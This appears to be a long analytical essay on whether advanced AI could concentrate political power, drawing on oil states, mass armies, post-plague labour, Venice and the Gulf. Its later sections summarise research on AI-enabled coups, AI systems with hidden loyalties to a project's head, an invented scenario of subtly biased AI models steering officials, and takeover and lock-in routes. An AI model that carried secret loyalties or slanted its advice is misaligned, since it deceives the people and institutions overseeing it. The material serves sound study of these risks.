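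Researchers still disagree about whether the resource curse exists. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner) points to Venezuela, where oil arguably paid for decades of democracy, and to Indonesia and Mexico, which became democratic despite being major producers. The sample may also be biased. Some small Gulf monarchies might not have survived as separate states without oil, in which case oil added dictatorships to the data without making any existing country less democratic. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) finds no consensus on the curse as a whole but substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

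Most of the evidence on oil concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, and Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect of oil on existing democracies. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* reports research on 740 giant oil and gas fields, which found that discoveries made leaders more secure in power only in countries below a certain level of democracy. That group included Saudi Arabia and Qatar but not Norway. The oil record therefore gives some reason to expect AI revenue to prolong existing dictatorships, but much less reason to expect it to turn rich democracies into dictatorships.

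Oil seems to have protected rulers only after the money began going to their governments instead of foreign companies. If private developers keep most of the income from AI, we can infer little from oil about how secure the government will be. It would then be more important to ask what the developers could demand of the government.

### Mass armies and political rights

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed the best-known link between armies and equality in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His military participation ratio is the share of a population that the state uses for war. He argued that a high ratio tends to reduce social differences, because rulers who need many people to fight have to offer them something in return. He thought it also mattered how easily rulers could suppress the population, since a well-armed elite can make people fight without giving them much.

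This argument would be hard to test if states chose large armies for the same reasons that they granted rights, so it helps to know what else determined the size of armies. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) argues that the main cause was transport. Soldiers could always march to a battlefield, but their food and ammunition had to travel by wagon, and an army that lived off the land soon stripped it bare. Railways could supply millions of men in one place, and the telegraph helped generals command them. Later, guided weapons could destroy targets from far away, so states gained less from mass armies.

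Onorato and colleagues assembled data on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and compared each power's wartime armies before and after three dates:

- After 1789, when the French Revolution began, armies were not measurably larger.
- After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, armies were larger by about 2 million men on average. The share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 1.6 percent in the wars of the eighteenth century.
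- After 1970, around the time that modern cruise missiles became practical, the share fell back to roughly where it had been before 1859.

Dates alone are weak evidence, because many things changed in the same years. Onorato and colleagues also used the length of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles. Longer railways were associated with larger armies, and cruise missiles with smaller ones. Other research found that governments expecting war mostly took control of existing lines and seldom built more, which makes it less likely that states built railways because they wanted large armies. The evidence on missiles is weaker, since great powers have fought few wars since 1970. Historians also disagree about the French Revolution. *Cliometric Approaches to War*, a review of work by economic historians, dates the era of total war from the Revolution and Napoleon.

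Votes and taxes did change during the mass wars. Britain gave the vote to all men over 21 and most women over 30 in 1918, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to be drafted was old enough to vote. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Onorato and colleagues cite research that links the mass wars to more progressive taxes and a sharp fall in the share of income going to the rich. Many people also thought it unfair that poor men risked their lives while others profited from the war, so the change may have come from a sense of justice as well as from bargaining power.

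The argument has many exceptions. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. Communist China introduced it in 1953 and has never held competitive national elections. Conversely, France gave all adult men the vote in 1848, before railways made armies of millions possible, and women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without a mass war. The need for many soldiers therefore did not guarantee political rights, and people sometimes gained those rights without it. That need may have helped most where people could already organise and make demands.

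The end of the mass army partly tests whether rights outlast the need that helped produce them. Britain stopped conscripting soldiers in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither has taken the vote away from the people it no longer drafts. The top rate of American income tax did fall, from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988, but that had several other possible causes. The survival of voting rights gives mild support to the view that institutions will withstand automation. But both governments still needed nearly everyone as a worker or taxpayer, so people lost one kind of leverage and kept the others.

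AI could widen or narrow participation in armies. Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* describes drones as increasingly the infantryman's basic weapon and notes that the US Army is ordering a million of them. Cheap drones might spread military power as iron weapons once did if each one needs a human operator. But if one officer can direct ten thousand, the participation ratio could fall far below anything in the data from 1600 to 2000.

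### Labour scarcity after the Black Death

The plague reached Europe in 1347 and killed perhaps a third to a half of its people within a few years. The survivors had as much land as before and far fewer people to work it. The English government ordered labourers to accept pre-plague wages, first by an ordinance in 1349 and then by a statute in 1351. But lords competed for tenants, and a peasant who disliked the terms could slip away to another manor or a town. Over the following century, the real wages of English labourers roughly doubled, and by 1500 serfdom had largely disappeared.

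In much of eastern Europe, serfdom became stricter instead. Lords in Prussia, Poland and Bohemia tied peasants to the land and demanded more days of unpaid work, and Russia's law code of 1649 removed the time limit on recovering runaways. Scarce labour thus seems to have freed peasants in western Europe but preceded their enserfment in the east.

Both outcomes have a plausible economic explanation. Scarce workers can demand more pay, but scarcity also gives landowners more reason to use force. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that where land is plentiful, nobody needs to work for a landlord, so landlords have to stop people from leaving. The historian Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that population alone could not explain why similar losses led to opposite results. He put more weight on the balance of power between lords and peasants, including how well villages could organise to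 defend their rights.

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky combined the two economic effects in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). In their model, an employer can attract a worker with pay, or spend money on force that makes leaving less attractive. Let V be the value of the worker's output to the employer and u what the worker could get elsewhere. In the simplest version, the employer uses more force as

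V − u

grows. Scarcity raises V, because the goods that workers produce become more valuable. It can also raise u, because other employers want the same workers. The outcome depends on which rises more.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the plague V is 10 and u is 6 in both regions, so the gap is 4. Afterwards V rises to 15 in both. In the west, where towns and rival lords offer work, u rises to 14 and the gap shrinks to 1. In the east, where towns are weak and lords return one another's runaways, u rises only to 8 and the gap widens to 7. The same shock could therefore make force a waste of money in the west and a good investment in the east.

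The model cannot settle the historical dispute. Towns may have been weak in the east partly because lords were strong, which again raises Brenner's question of where the lords' power came from. Much of the eastern tightening also came one to three centuries after the plague, when landowners could sell grain to western Europe. That trade would have raised V even without a labour shortage. Outcomes also varied within the west. Catalan lords tightened servitude after the plague, and their peasants won release from its harshest obligations only in 1486, after decades of conflict. England is the most familiar example in English-language accounts, but it is also one of the clearest successes, so generalising from it alone amounts to selecting a case by its outcome.

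AGI would lower V, because an employer who can get the same work cheaply from a machine has little to gain by forcing anyone to do it. Automation should therefore make slavery and serfdom less profitable, but it does not protect people from other mistreatment, such as being driven off land that the owners want for something else.

The more useful lesson, which concerns u, is that English peasants gained because they had somewhere else to go as well as because their work was valuable. After AGI, a person's alternative to accepting a powerful owner's terms might be land, savings, a payment the owner could not stop, or a capable AI model on hardware she controlled. These could preserve some independence even if nobody wanted to hire her.

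### Energy, competition and values

The historian Ian Morris makes a much broader claim in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that how a society gets its energy determines how large and dense it can be, which kinds of organisation work best at that size and, over time, which values people hold. Foragers mostly valued equality, since small mobile groups could not support much wealth or rank. Farmers came to accept kings, inherited status and the authority of men over women. Users of fossil fuels came to favour democracy and equality between the sexes, but still tolerated considerable inequality of wealth.

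In Morris's account, values spread largely through competition. Societies whose values suited their source of energy grew richer and stronger, and the others copied them or lost ground. *The Intelligence Curse* draws on Morris to argue that industrial states became freer partly because they needed educated workers, wealthy consumers and independent scientists. It then argues that if AI made states with powerless populations more competitive, states that treated their people well might have to imitate them or risk defeat.

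AI is not a source of energy, so this extension needs a looser version of the theory, in which values follow whatever method of production makes a society strong. This version is supported by a detail in *The Intelligence Curse*, that farming societies that used hoes were often much less patriarchal than those that used ploughs, which reward upper-body strength. Both got their energy from farming, so the kind of work people did apparently mattered more than the energy source.

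Morris's book includes replies from several critics. The classicist Richard Seaford objects that the values recorded in farming societies were often those of the ruling class, and that such societies varied more than the theory allows. Classical Athens depended on farming, yet its male citizens governed themselves. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes the values people hold from those they ought to hold. Rule by a few would not be right just because it had become the most efficient arrangement, and people who believed their values were merely useful might find it hard to keep them.

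The industrial age also contains counterexamples. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union burned fossil fuels on a vast scale without becoming liberal. Morris could reply that both lost to more liberal rivals, but China has grown rich under one-party rule and has not lost. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so there are several cases in which to check what followed, but industrialisation began once, in Britain, and spread through trade, imitation and conquest. Much of the resemblance between industrial societies could come from contact with a few powerful liberal countries, in which case it is weak evidence of what industry by itself requires.

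### Outside the range of the evidence

None of these cases involved a way to replace nearly all human work. Brunei topped Ross's list of oil-reliant states, with fuel exports worth 48 percent of its economy, but the rest of its economy still needed human workers. Guided weapons replaced many soldiers, but people built the weapons and paid for them through taxes. After the plague, English lords had no substitute for peasants. If they could have bought harvesting machines that ran themselves, the same deaths might not have raised wages.

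Each case changed only one or two of the things that rulers need from people. An oil state can do without most taxes but still needs soldiers and officials, and a state with guided missiles needs fewer soldiers but just as many taxpayers. If people lose a little power each time rulers need one less thing from them, the modest effects in the oil data might be a fair guide to AGI's effects. But a single remaining need might protect people almost as well as several, because a government that has to keep its taxpayers content cannot easily mistreat them in other ways. In that case, the historical effects would be small because some need always remained, and they would not show what would happen if rulers needed nothing from people.

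## Concentrated access in a stable society

If rulers needed nothing from the population, a few people could hold the capable AI, keep most of the income it earned and stay in power for a very long time. Such a society need not be poor. Suppose AI raises national income tenfold, 95 percent of the new total goes to the holders of the AI, and they pay a tenth of their share to everyone else. These payments alone would nearly equal today's national income. If the holders later cut the payment from 10 percent to 1 percent, they would become 10 percent richer and everyone else would become 59 percent poorer. Few people could escape this dependence because, as Laine argues, those who started poor would have lost their main way of becoming rich.

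The holders might abolish elections, but they might not need to. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes an invented America in which a council of officials and company executives now runs AI development. By 2032, AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60 percent of the computing capacity behind American AI. The council's economic models run on one of the merging companies' systems and are subtly biased towards that company. They predict economic collapse if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. The country still has a president, but he can no longer overrule the companies. 80,000 Hours adds that AI might change society so quickly that elections every few years would have little influence.

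### What has ended autocracies

Autocracies have usually ended through succession, disloyal agents, revolt, foreign defeat or economic failure, often in combination. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, that this record is weak evidence about the future because AGI could remove most of these causes. The table applies their reasoning to each cause.

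| Cause | Example | What AI could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | Stalin's heirs ended his mass terror after he died in 1953 | Rulers might live much longer, or leave AI systems that follow their wishes | Disputes over who may instruct the systems |
| Disloyal agents | Romania's army changed sides in December 1989 | Machines could replace soldiers and officials | The few people who control the machines |
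| Revolt | Strikes by oil workers helped to topple the Shah of Iran in 1979 | People would have no labour to withhold, and surveillance would be cheap | Sabotage and hacking |
| Foreign defeat | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A regime that outmatched every rival would have nobody to fear | Any rival of similar strength |
| Economic failure | The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 after years of decline | Output would not depend on people's effort | Bad decisions, and rivals that grow faster |

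The evidence on succession is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people did not age.

Sandberg's figure could mislead, because a ruler removed by one cause can't later be removed by another. For example, a ruler with a yearly risk of 8 percent of losing power to coups, revolts and wars, and 2 percent of losing it to old age, could expect to rule for about 10 years. Ending ageing would raise this to only 12.5 years, while ending the other risks would raise it to 50. If both were ended, his rule would have no expected end.

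Loyal machines would therefore make more difference than longer lives, since they would neither join a rebellion nor stand aside from it. Some rebellions succeed even when the ruler's supporters resist, but these would fail against a strong enough regime.

AI surveillance could be cheap. In 2022, it cost about 10 dollars an hour to rent eight AI chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Using them to watch one person constantly would have cost about 88,000 dollars a year. Finnveden and colleagues report that computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade, so the same surveillance might cost between 300 and 15,000 dollars per person a year a decade later, or between 3 billion and 146 billion dollars a year for a country of 10 million people. This covers only the hardware and assumes that AI can do the watching as well as a person. They think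 a dominant regime could probably manage with far less surveillance, since it would mainly have to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction or leaving to build a rival power in space.

Defeat by a foreign power is much harder to rule out. The paper's claim about permanence assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. A dictator with automated police in one country would not meet that condition. He would also need to keep up with his rivals' economies, whereas a regime without rivals could survive stagnation. Foreign prosperity can weaken a regime even without a war. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier.

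### Keeping a regime's purpose fixed

Human institutions drift from their founders' intentions because each generation interprets the founders' instructions differently. An AI-run institution could store its founders' values in great detail, perhaps in AI systems that had questioned them at length about difficult cases.

Copying protects stored values from accidental damage. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption in a year, and the institution repairs its copies every year by majority vote. With three copies, the chance that the majority is corrupt in a given year is about 3 in a million. With five, it is about 1 in 100 million. These figures assume the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them in different places.

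Changes in the systems' goals are harder to prevent, because they might happen as the systems learn about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving difficult decisions to a fresh copy whose goals have had no chance to change. An institution could also test its systems in simulated crises, or ask many systems with different experiences and follow the majority.

A majority vote among the copies protects only against random drift. If a single argument persuaded every copy, they would all change together. An institution that feared this could keep its systems away from such arguments, in the extreme case by ending all progress in philosophy, but it would then be stable partly because it could no longer discover that it was wrong.

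The paper presents its arguments that values could be stored and rebels defended against as fairly solid, and its argument that AI systems would keep the same goals as less certain. It claims that very long-lasting institutions would be feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. However, rulers might create one without choosing permanence at the outset. They might first arrange a few decades of security because AI was changing the world dangerously fast, then extend it to centuries as the technology improved.

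### From the first AGI project to a world government

A regime could remove the threat of foreign defeat by becoming the government of the whole world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its author describes as work in progress, explains how the first project to build AGI might do this without setting out to:

1. The project decides whose instructions its AGI follows. The obvious choice is its own governing board, which then also controls every later system the project builds.
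2. AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.
3. The project's lead becomes so large that it could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up.
4. The project then decides what happens to the world. It could share its models or hand them to political leaders, but nobody could make it do so.

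The argument depends mostly on the second step. Progress would have to be very fast, last a long time and need little from outsiders. If progress stalled or the technology leaked, competitors would catch up and existing governments would stay in power. In Sytsma's simulations of national leads, nearly all the cases of extreme dominance involved AI that sped up its own development. The argument is therefore much weaker for anyone who doubts that AI will do this.

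Other powers could also intervene. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its home country's government has far more force and can monitor it and take it over. A national project has no such authority above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts unless it shared the model. These threats would work less well against a coalition of governments that controlled the whole chip supply chain and had fewer outside enemies.

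Forethought nevertheless concludes that the possibility of a world government makes a coalition more desirable, because the coalition's members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. By this account, a coalition project is the least likely to produce a dictator but also the hardest for outsiders to stop. A reader who thinks a world government can probably be avoided might therefore prefer a weaker project, while one who thinks it is coming anyway has good reason to want many governments running it.

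The note favours a coalition of democracies over a project that all countries govern, partly because the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power. It also argues that including everyone adds relatively little diversity of values, although a coalition would leave billions of people without a vote. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten.

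Votes within the coalition would be harder to allocate than in an ordinary parliament, because if each person had one vote, a country that could create a billion digital citizens could outvote the rest. Forethought suggests fixed voting shares roughly proportional to initial populations, and an agreement that expires after some years so that members can design something better. It admits that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

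Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. The commitment problem applies to this offer. Before AGI, the coalition would have good reason to make such promises, because frightened outsiders might steal its models or bomb its data centres. Once no one could defeat it, the coalition would have no comparable reason to keep its promises.

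### Venice opens and then closes

In Venice, wide access to lucrative trade helped to create the oligarchy that later closed off that access. Puga and Trefler (2014) traced this over eight centuries in *International Trade and Institutional Change*. From 810 to 1032, every doge, the ruler of Venice, was related to another doge. Trade with the eastern Mediterranean then enriched many new families, who wanted a say in government. In 1032, a silk merchant became doge after a revolt, and doges stopped choosing their successors. After another doge was assassinated in 1172, the leading merchants set up a parliament, the Great Council. By 1192, the doge could do almost nothing without a council's approval.

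A contract called the colleganza let people without capital take part in trade. Typically, an investor at home supplied all the money, bore any loss and took 75 percent of the profit, while a travelling merchant took the other 25 percent. If a voyage doubled an investment of 300 pounds, the traveller earned 75 pounds and could later become an investor himself.

New wealth brought political power. Of the 162 families in Venice's Great Council in the early 1260s, 47 had lost all their seats by the mid-1290s, and 50 new families had entered. Some of the greatest families were losing ground. On 28 February 1297, after several failed attempts, the established families won a vote that gave them control over who could join. By 1323, only men whose fathers and grandfathers had sat in the Council could be members. The share of families leaving the Council each year fell from 1.2 percent to 0.14 percent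 after 1323.

The closing families also let many rivals in. The Council grew from an average of 415 members to about 950, and 107 of its 257 families in 1323 had held no seats just before the closure. Puga and Trefler explain this with a simple model of force. Let N be the share of the population that belongs to the ruling group, and suppose that each member fights as effectively as f outsiders. The rulers can defeat a revolt by everyone else if

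fN ≥ 1 − N, which is the same as N ≥ 1/(1 + f).

If f is 3, the rulers must make up at least a quarter of the population, so a smaller group has to admit new members before it can safely exclude the rest. If automated weapons raised f to 9,999, one person in 10,000 would be enough to rule. Venice's oligarchs had to share their privileges with potential rebels, which the holders of an AI army might not need to do.

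Venice's rulers also used force. Armed opponents tried to overturn the closure in 1300 and 1310, and both times someone revealed the plot. After the second attempt, the rulers created the Council of Ten to hunt down the plotters' supporters. It grew into a permanent security service with its own police.

Economic closure followed political closure. From the 1320s, only nobles could bid to operate the state's trading galleys, which carried the most valuable goods. A law of 1324 forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth. The table shows how often commoners (people from families outside the Great Council) appear in the surviving colleganza contracts.

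| Period | Surviving contracts | Contracts involving a commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 51% |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 27% |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 3% |

The last figure represents a single contract. No contracts survive from 1262 to 1309, so the table cannot show exactly when the decline began, but a comparison using only one notary's records found a similar drop after 1324.

Concentration continued within the nobility. Between 1495 and 1529, 30 people from just 17 families held 38 percent of all galley shares. Many other nobles became poor, but unlike poor commoners, they could vote in the Great Council, and they used their votes to reserve government jobs for themselves. The oligarchy survived internal opposition for five centuries and ended when the republic surrendered to Napoleon's army in 1797.

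Historians disagree about why Venice closed. Some attribute the revolts to personal grievances or rivalry between clans, and Puga and Trefler reject an older view that the nobility governed selflessly for everyone. The comparison with AI also has limits. A galley needed more than 150 crew, and commoners could still trade in cheaper goods or earn a living in wool, glass and printing. Full automation would leave people fewer alternatives. Hundreds of men also shared power in Venice under strict rules, so its long survival is weak evidence of how long a single dictator with loyal machines would last.

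### Payments without political rights in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies come closer to an economy in which rulers pay their people from the income of an asset. In 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about 3,600 dollars at the time) and more than a year of free basic food. Saudi Arabia announced about 130 billion dollars of spending, including new housing and 60,000 jobs in the security services.

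Citizens have little power to stop a ruler from cutting these benefits or restricting who qualifies for them. In 2020, when oil prices fell, the Saudi government tripled its sales tax to 15 percent and stopped a cost-of-living allowance. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for most of the years since 1963, but the emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years. Since then, the government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, on which many benefits depend.

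The payments of 2011 are weak evidence that secure rulers are generous, because the rulers who made them were afraid of revolt. If AI removed that fear, it would also remove one of the main reasons to pay. Family pride, religion and concern for their subjects might still lead some rulers to pay, but the Gulf's history cannot show how much they would give for those reasons alone.

Gulf rulers also depend on people far more than the holders of AGI would. Foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work. They have little leverage because the rulers can deport them if they strike, so relying on them partly resembles automation. But the rulers still need human soldiers, foreign customers and powerful allies. Iraq conquered Kuwait within days in August 1990, and the monarchy returned only because an American-led coalition drove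 the Iraqis out. Oil did not keep the Shah of Iran or Libya's Muammar Gaddafi in power, so judging oil-funded rule only by the monarchies that survived would overstate its stability.

### Norway's institutions came first

Norway found its first great oil field in 1969. Its constitution dated from 1814, its governments had been answerable to parliament since 1884, and women as well as men had been able to vote since 1913. Voters could therefore decide what to do with the oil money before anyone had used it to build a regime.

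The Norwegian state took a large part of the income through taxes and direct ownership, and parliament created a fund in 1990 to save it for later generations. At the end of 2024, the fund held about 19.7 trillion kroner, or about 3.5 million per person. Under a rule adopted in 2001, governments should on average spend only the fund's expected real return, now set at 3 percent a year, which would be about 105,000 kroner per person. The money pays for public services through the ordinary budget, and voters can replace the government that spends it.

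Norway's experience suggests that sudden wealth from an asset need not concentrate power if strong institutions already control the asset. This supports settling who owns and controls AI before the largest profits arrive. But Norwegians also kept their economic leverage, because the government still depends on their work and taxes. Norway therefore cannot show whether its institutions would have lasted if oil had made everyone's work unnecessary. It is also one small, fairly equal country, which makes it weak evidence for what would happen elsewhere.

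### The case for concentrated control

Concentration could have advantages, according to 80,000 Hours, which nonetheless considers extreme concentration one of the world's most pressing problems. A sole developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety. War between great powers would no longer be a danger if one country held all the power. Fewer people would be able to use AI to make biological weapons. The economy might also be so rich that even people without power lived better than today's richest people.

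Secure rulers might also be less cruel. Many autocrats censor and torture because they fear losing power, and a ruler whom nobody could remove would not have that reason. He might even have taken power reluctantly, to stop a reckless AI race.

These benefits would come only once power was secure, and the struggle to secure it could be more dangerous than ordinary competition. Countries that expected the winner to rule permanently would have more reason to cut corners or attack first. 80,000 Hours also argues that regulation, international agreements and better safety techniques could reduce the same dangers without a dictatorship. The defence is therefore most persuasive to someone who expects those alternatives to fail, as they might if very destructive weapons became cheap and easy to hide.

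The population would also have no way to hold the rulers to their good intentions. A ruler may be spiteful or fanatical even when he is safe, and people who seize power may be more selfish than most. A kind ruler could change his mind once other people's interests became inconvenient. Even if he stayed kind, he could make his moral blind spots permanent, as the Romans might have done with slavery.

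AI might make a ruler's generosity binding. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to carry out a compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it. In principle, such systems could pay everyone an income that no later ruler could stop, or protect elections while leaving voters free to change everything else. But they would bind a ruler only if he could no longer reprogram them, which would mean giving up part of his control. He would have the strongest reason to accept that limit while he still needed other people's agreement to take or keep power.

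## Concentrated access in an unstable society

Before anyone has secure power, the holders of advanced AI may prefer fighting for power to accepting limits on it. For example, several parties might each be strong enough to frighten the others but too weak to rule safely. A president commands the police but rents the AI that runs the tax office. The company that owns this AI could switch it off but has no soldiers. The generals have soldiers, or machines that do soldiers' work, and a foreign rival can threaten all of them.

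Such a society may look orderly from day to day, but everyone with access to advanced AI has to prepare for a fight over who governs next.

### What insecurity does to investment

Suppose that an automated factory costs 100 million dollars and earns 15 million a year, and that its owner could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere without risk. If h is the chance each year that a rival seizes the factory before the year's earnings arrive, the factory is worth

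15 × (1 − h) / (0.05 + h) million dollars.

With no risk of seizure, the project is worth 300 million, three times its cost. With a risk of 5 percent a year, it is worth 142.5 million. With a risk of 10 percent, it is worth 90 million, which is less than it costs, so nobody builds it. Owners in an unstable society therefore favour projects that pay back quickly, or assets they can hide or move abroad.

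They also spend on protection, and this spending is hard to limit because what counts is how much each side has compared with its rivals. The economist Gordon Tullock developed a simple model of such contests. Two rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. A rival that spends x while the other spends y can expect to gain

V × x/(x + y) − x.

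When both choose their best response, each spends a quarter of V, so together they spend half of what the prize is worth. Five equal rivals would together spend four-fifths. The waste also grows when a small advantage is more decisive. If outspending a rival two to one gave four-to-one odds of winning, two rivals would together spend as much as the prize was worth. AI might create a contest of this kind if a small lead in research soon became a large one. The prize could be lasting control of an economy many times larger than today's, which would justify enormous spending even for a modest chance of winning.

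Rivalry would also change what the machines produce. Owners might put data centres underground instead of where electricity is cheapest, duplicate chip factories in case they lose one, and use robots to guard buildings instead of putting up houses. National income includes spending on drones and bunkers, so it could grow quickly while most people saw little benefit.

People without AI might do better in an unstable society than under secure rulers, at least for a time. Gulf monarchs paid their citizens most generously when they feared revolt, and rival factions might similarly compete for support by offering payments or voting rights. But they would mainly seek the support of people who could affect the outcome, such as technicians and soldiers. Their promises would also be unusually unreliable, because a faction could lose power before keeping them, or win and no longer need to.

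### Whether extreme concentration would prevent growth

Carvalho (2025), in the Oxford working paper *The political-economic risks of AI*, argues that concentration could destroy the growth expected from AI. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. In his account, AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. Social cohesion and human productivity then collapse, so growth may never take off as expected. The closest precedent he finds is the cultural devastation that colonialism brought to indigenous societies. The comparison suggests that people who lose their institutions and their place in society can become much less able to work and cooperate, an effect that a formula for wages and profits would leave out.

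The argument is strongest while the economy still needs people. Suppose machines and human work contribute equally to production, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and the number of machines quadruples. Output doubles if people work as before, but does not grow at all if social breakdown cuts useful human work by three-quarters.

Once machines can do nearly everything, a collapse in human productivity would barely reduce total output, although it would still be a disaster for the people affected. Concentrated access could then prevent growth mainly through seizures, sabotage and war. Carvalho's warning therefore applies most clearly to the years before full automation. If those years go badly, a society may never reach full automation.

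### Who could challenge whom

The main contenders have different strengths, and each depends on something that another controls.

| Contender | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Legal authority, police, power to take over companies | Technical knowledge, and freedom from courts, officials and voters |
| AI company | The models, and the people who train and update them | An army and legal authority |
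| Armed forces | Weapons and people trained to use them | Control over the suppliers of their software, and often unity |
| Rival state | Forces beyond the reach of another country's laws | Reliable knowledge of what its competitors have built |

Companies could gain power over governments as defence comes to require AI. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers already need AI to find and fix software flaws as quickly as AI systems can discover them. Auditors may need it against automated fraud, and police against intelligent drones. She expects every country's military eventually to depend wholly on AI for protection from everyone else's. A company with far better systems than its competitors would then have great power over the governments that relied on it. In June 2026, however, she considered the leading companies very close in capability and ChatGPT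 and Claude fairly interchangeable. While that remains true, a government threatened by one supplier can turn to another. Cotra thinks the danger would be particularly great if AI began to speed up its own development.

The British East India Company is a precedent for a company with the powers of a state. According to *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of a Bloomberg article by Gautam Mukunda, it collected taxes, ran courts and kept an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its money. Britain nationalised the company only after the Indian uprising of 1857, more than ninety years after it won the right to tax Bengal.

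The state eventually won that contest, but it had a great advantage because the company's army was in India and its directors lived in London, within reach of Parliament and the British courts. An AI company whose systems ran the government's own offices would be harder to discipline. Mukunda also warns that competition between AI companies does not guarantee safety, because companies that fail to win a monopoly will compete for power with one another and with the state. He points to the more than 29 million dollars that AI billionaires spent on a single congressional primary in New York, and to Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense over the company's refusal to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. Such a refusal can restrain a government, but it also gives the government a reason to look for a supplier that will agree.

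### Taking power with fewer helpers

People who plan a coup have usually needed many others to join in or stand aside, and any of them could refuse or reveal the plot. Venice's oligarchs survived two plots because people who knew of them talked. If each person who knows of a plot has a 2 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that it stays secret is 13 percent when 100 people know and 90 percent when only five do.

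Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove much of this need for helpers, even in established democracies. They give three reasons. Political or military leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally instead of the law. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve the government but side with the project's head when it matters. A few insiders could keep exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons development or hacking. 80,000 Hours adds that secretly loyal systems could pass their loyalty on to the next generation of AI, until such systems were working in the army.

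Such a coup would face considerable obstacles. Armies would have to hand over much of their force to machines, and generals have good reason to test the machines' obedience before they do. A secret loyalty would have to escape detection by the developer's staff and outside testers, who would have AI to help them look. If the army bought its systems from several suppliers, corrupting one might not be enough. Most powerful people would also lose from somebody else's coup, which gives them a reason to support safeguards. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies and that even a successful one would leave other governments and institutions outside the new ruler's control.

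These obstacles weaken if one project gets far ahead, because outsiders could then neither match its systems nor reliably inspect them. A government that is at war, or fears one, could also skip the tests. No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the case for taking the danger seriously rests on reasoning about what AI could do and on how past coups worked.

If a coup requires few helpers, the new ruler is also in danger. He has shown that a handful of people can capture the state, and the engineers who helped him know how they did it. He may face another coup unless he quickly gains sole control over the machines.

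### Estimates of how likely a narrow takeover is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November under the pseudonym nonplus, estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem. If there is a 50 percent chance that both happen, the chance of such a takeover with aligned AI is about 11.5 percent. The other 77 percent in the original estimate includes both democracy and rule by slightly larger groups, such as thirty people.

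Most of the estimated risk involves heads of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company, supplying legal authority that the company lacks in exchange for its technology. Routes involving a company leader add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and stop it.

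The figures rest largely on judgement. nonplus gives wide ranges and describes the estimates as a mixture of gut feeling and a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. Small changes in such inputs can greatly change the result. If a takeover required three independent steps, each with a 60 percent chance of success, its overall chance would be about 22 percent. At 50 percent per step it would be 12.5 percent, and at 70 percent about 34 percent.

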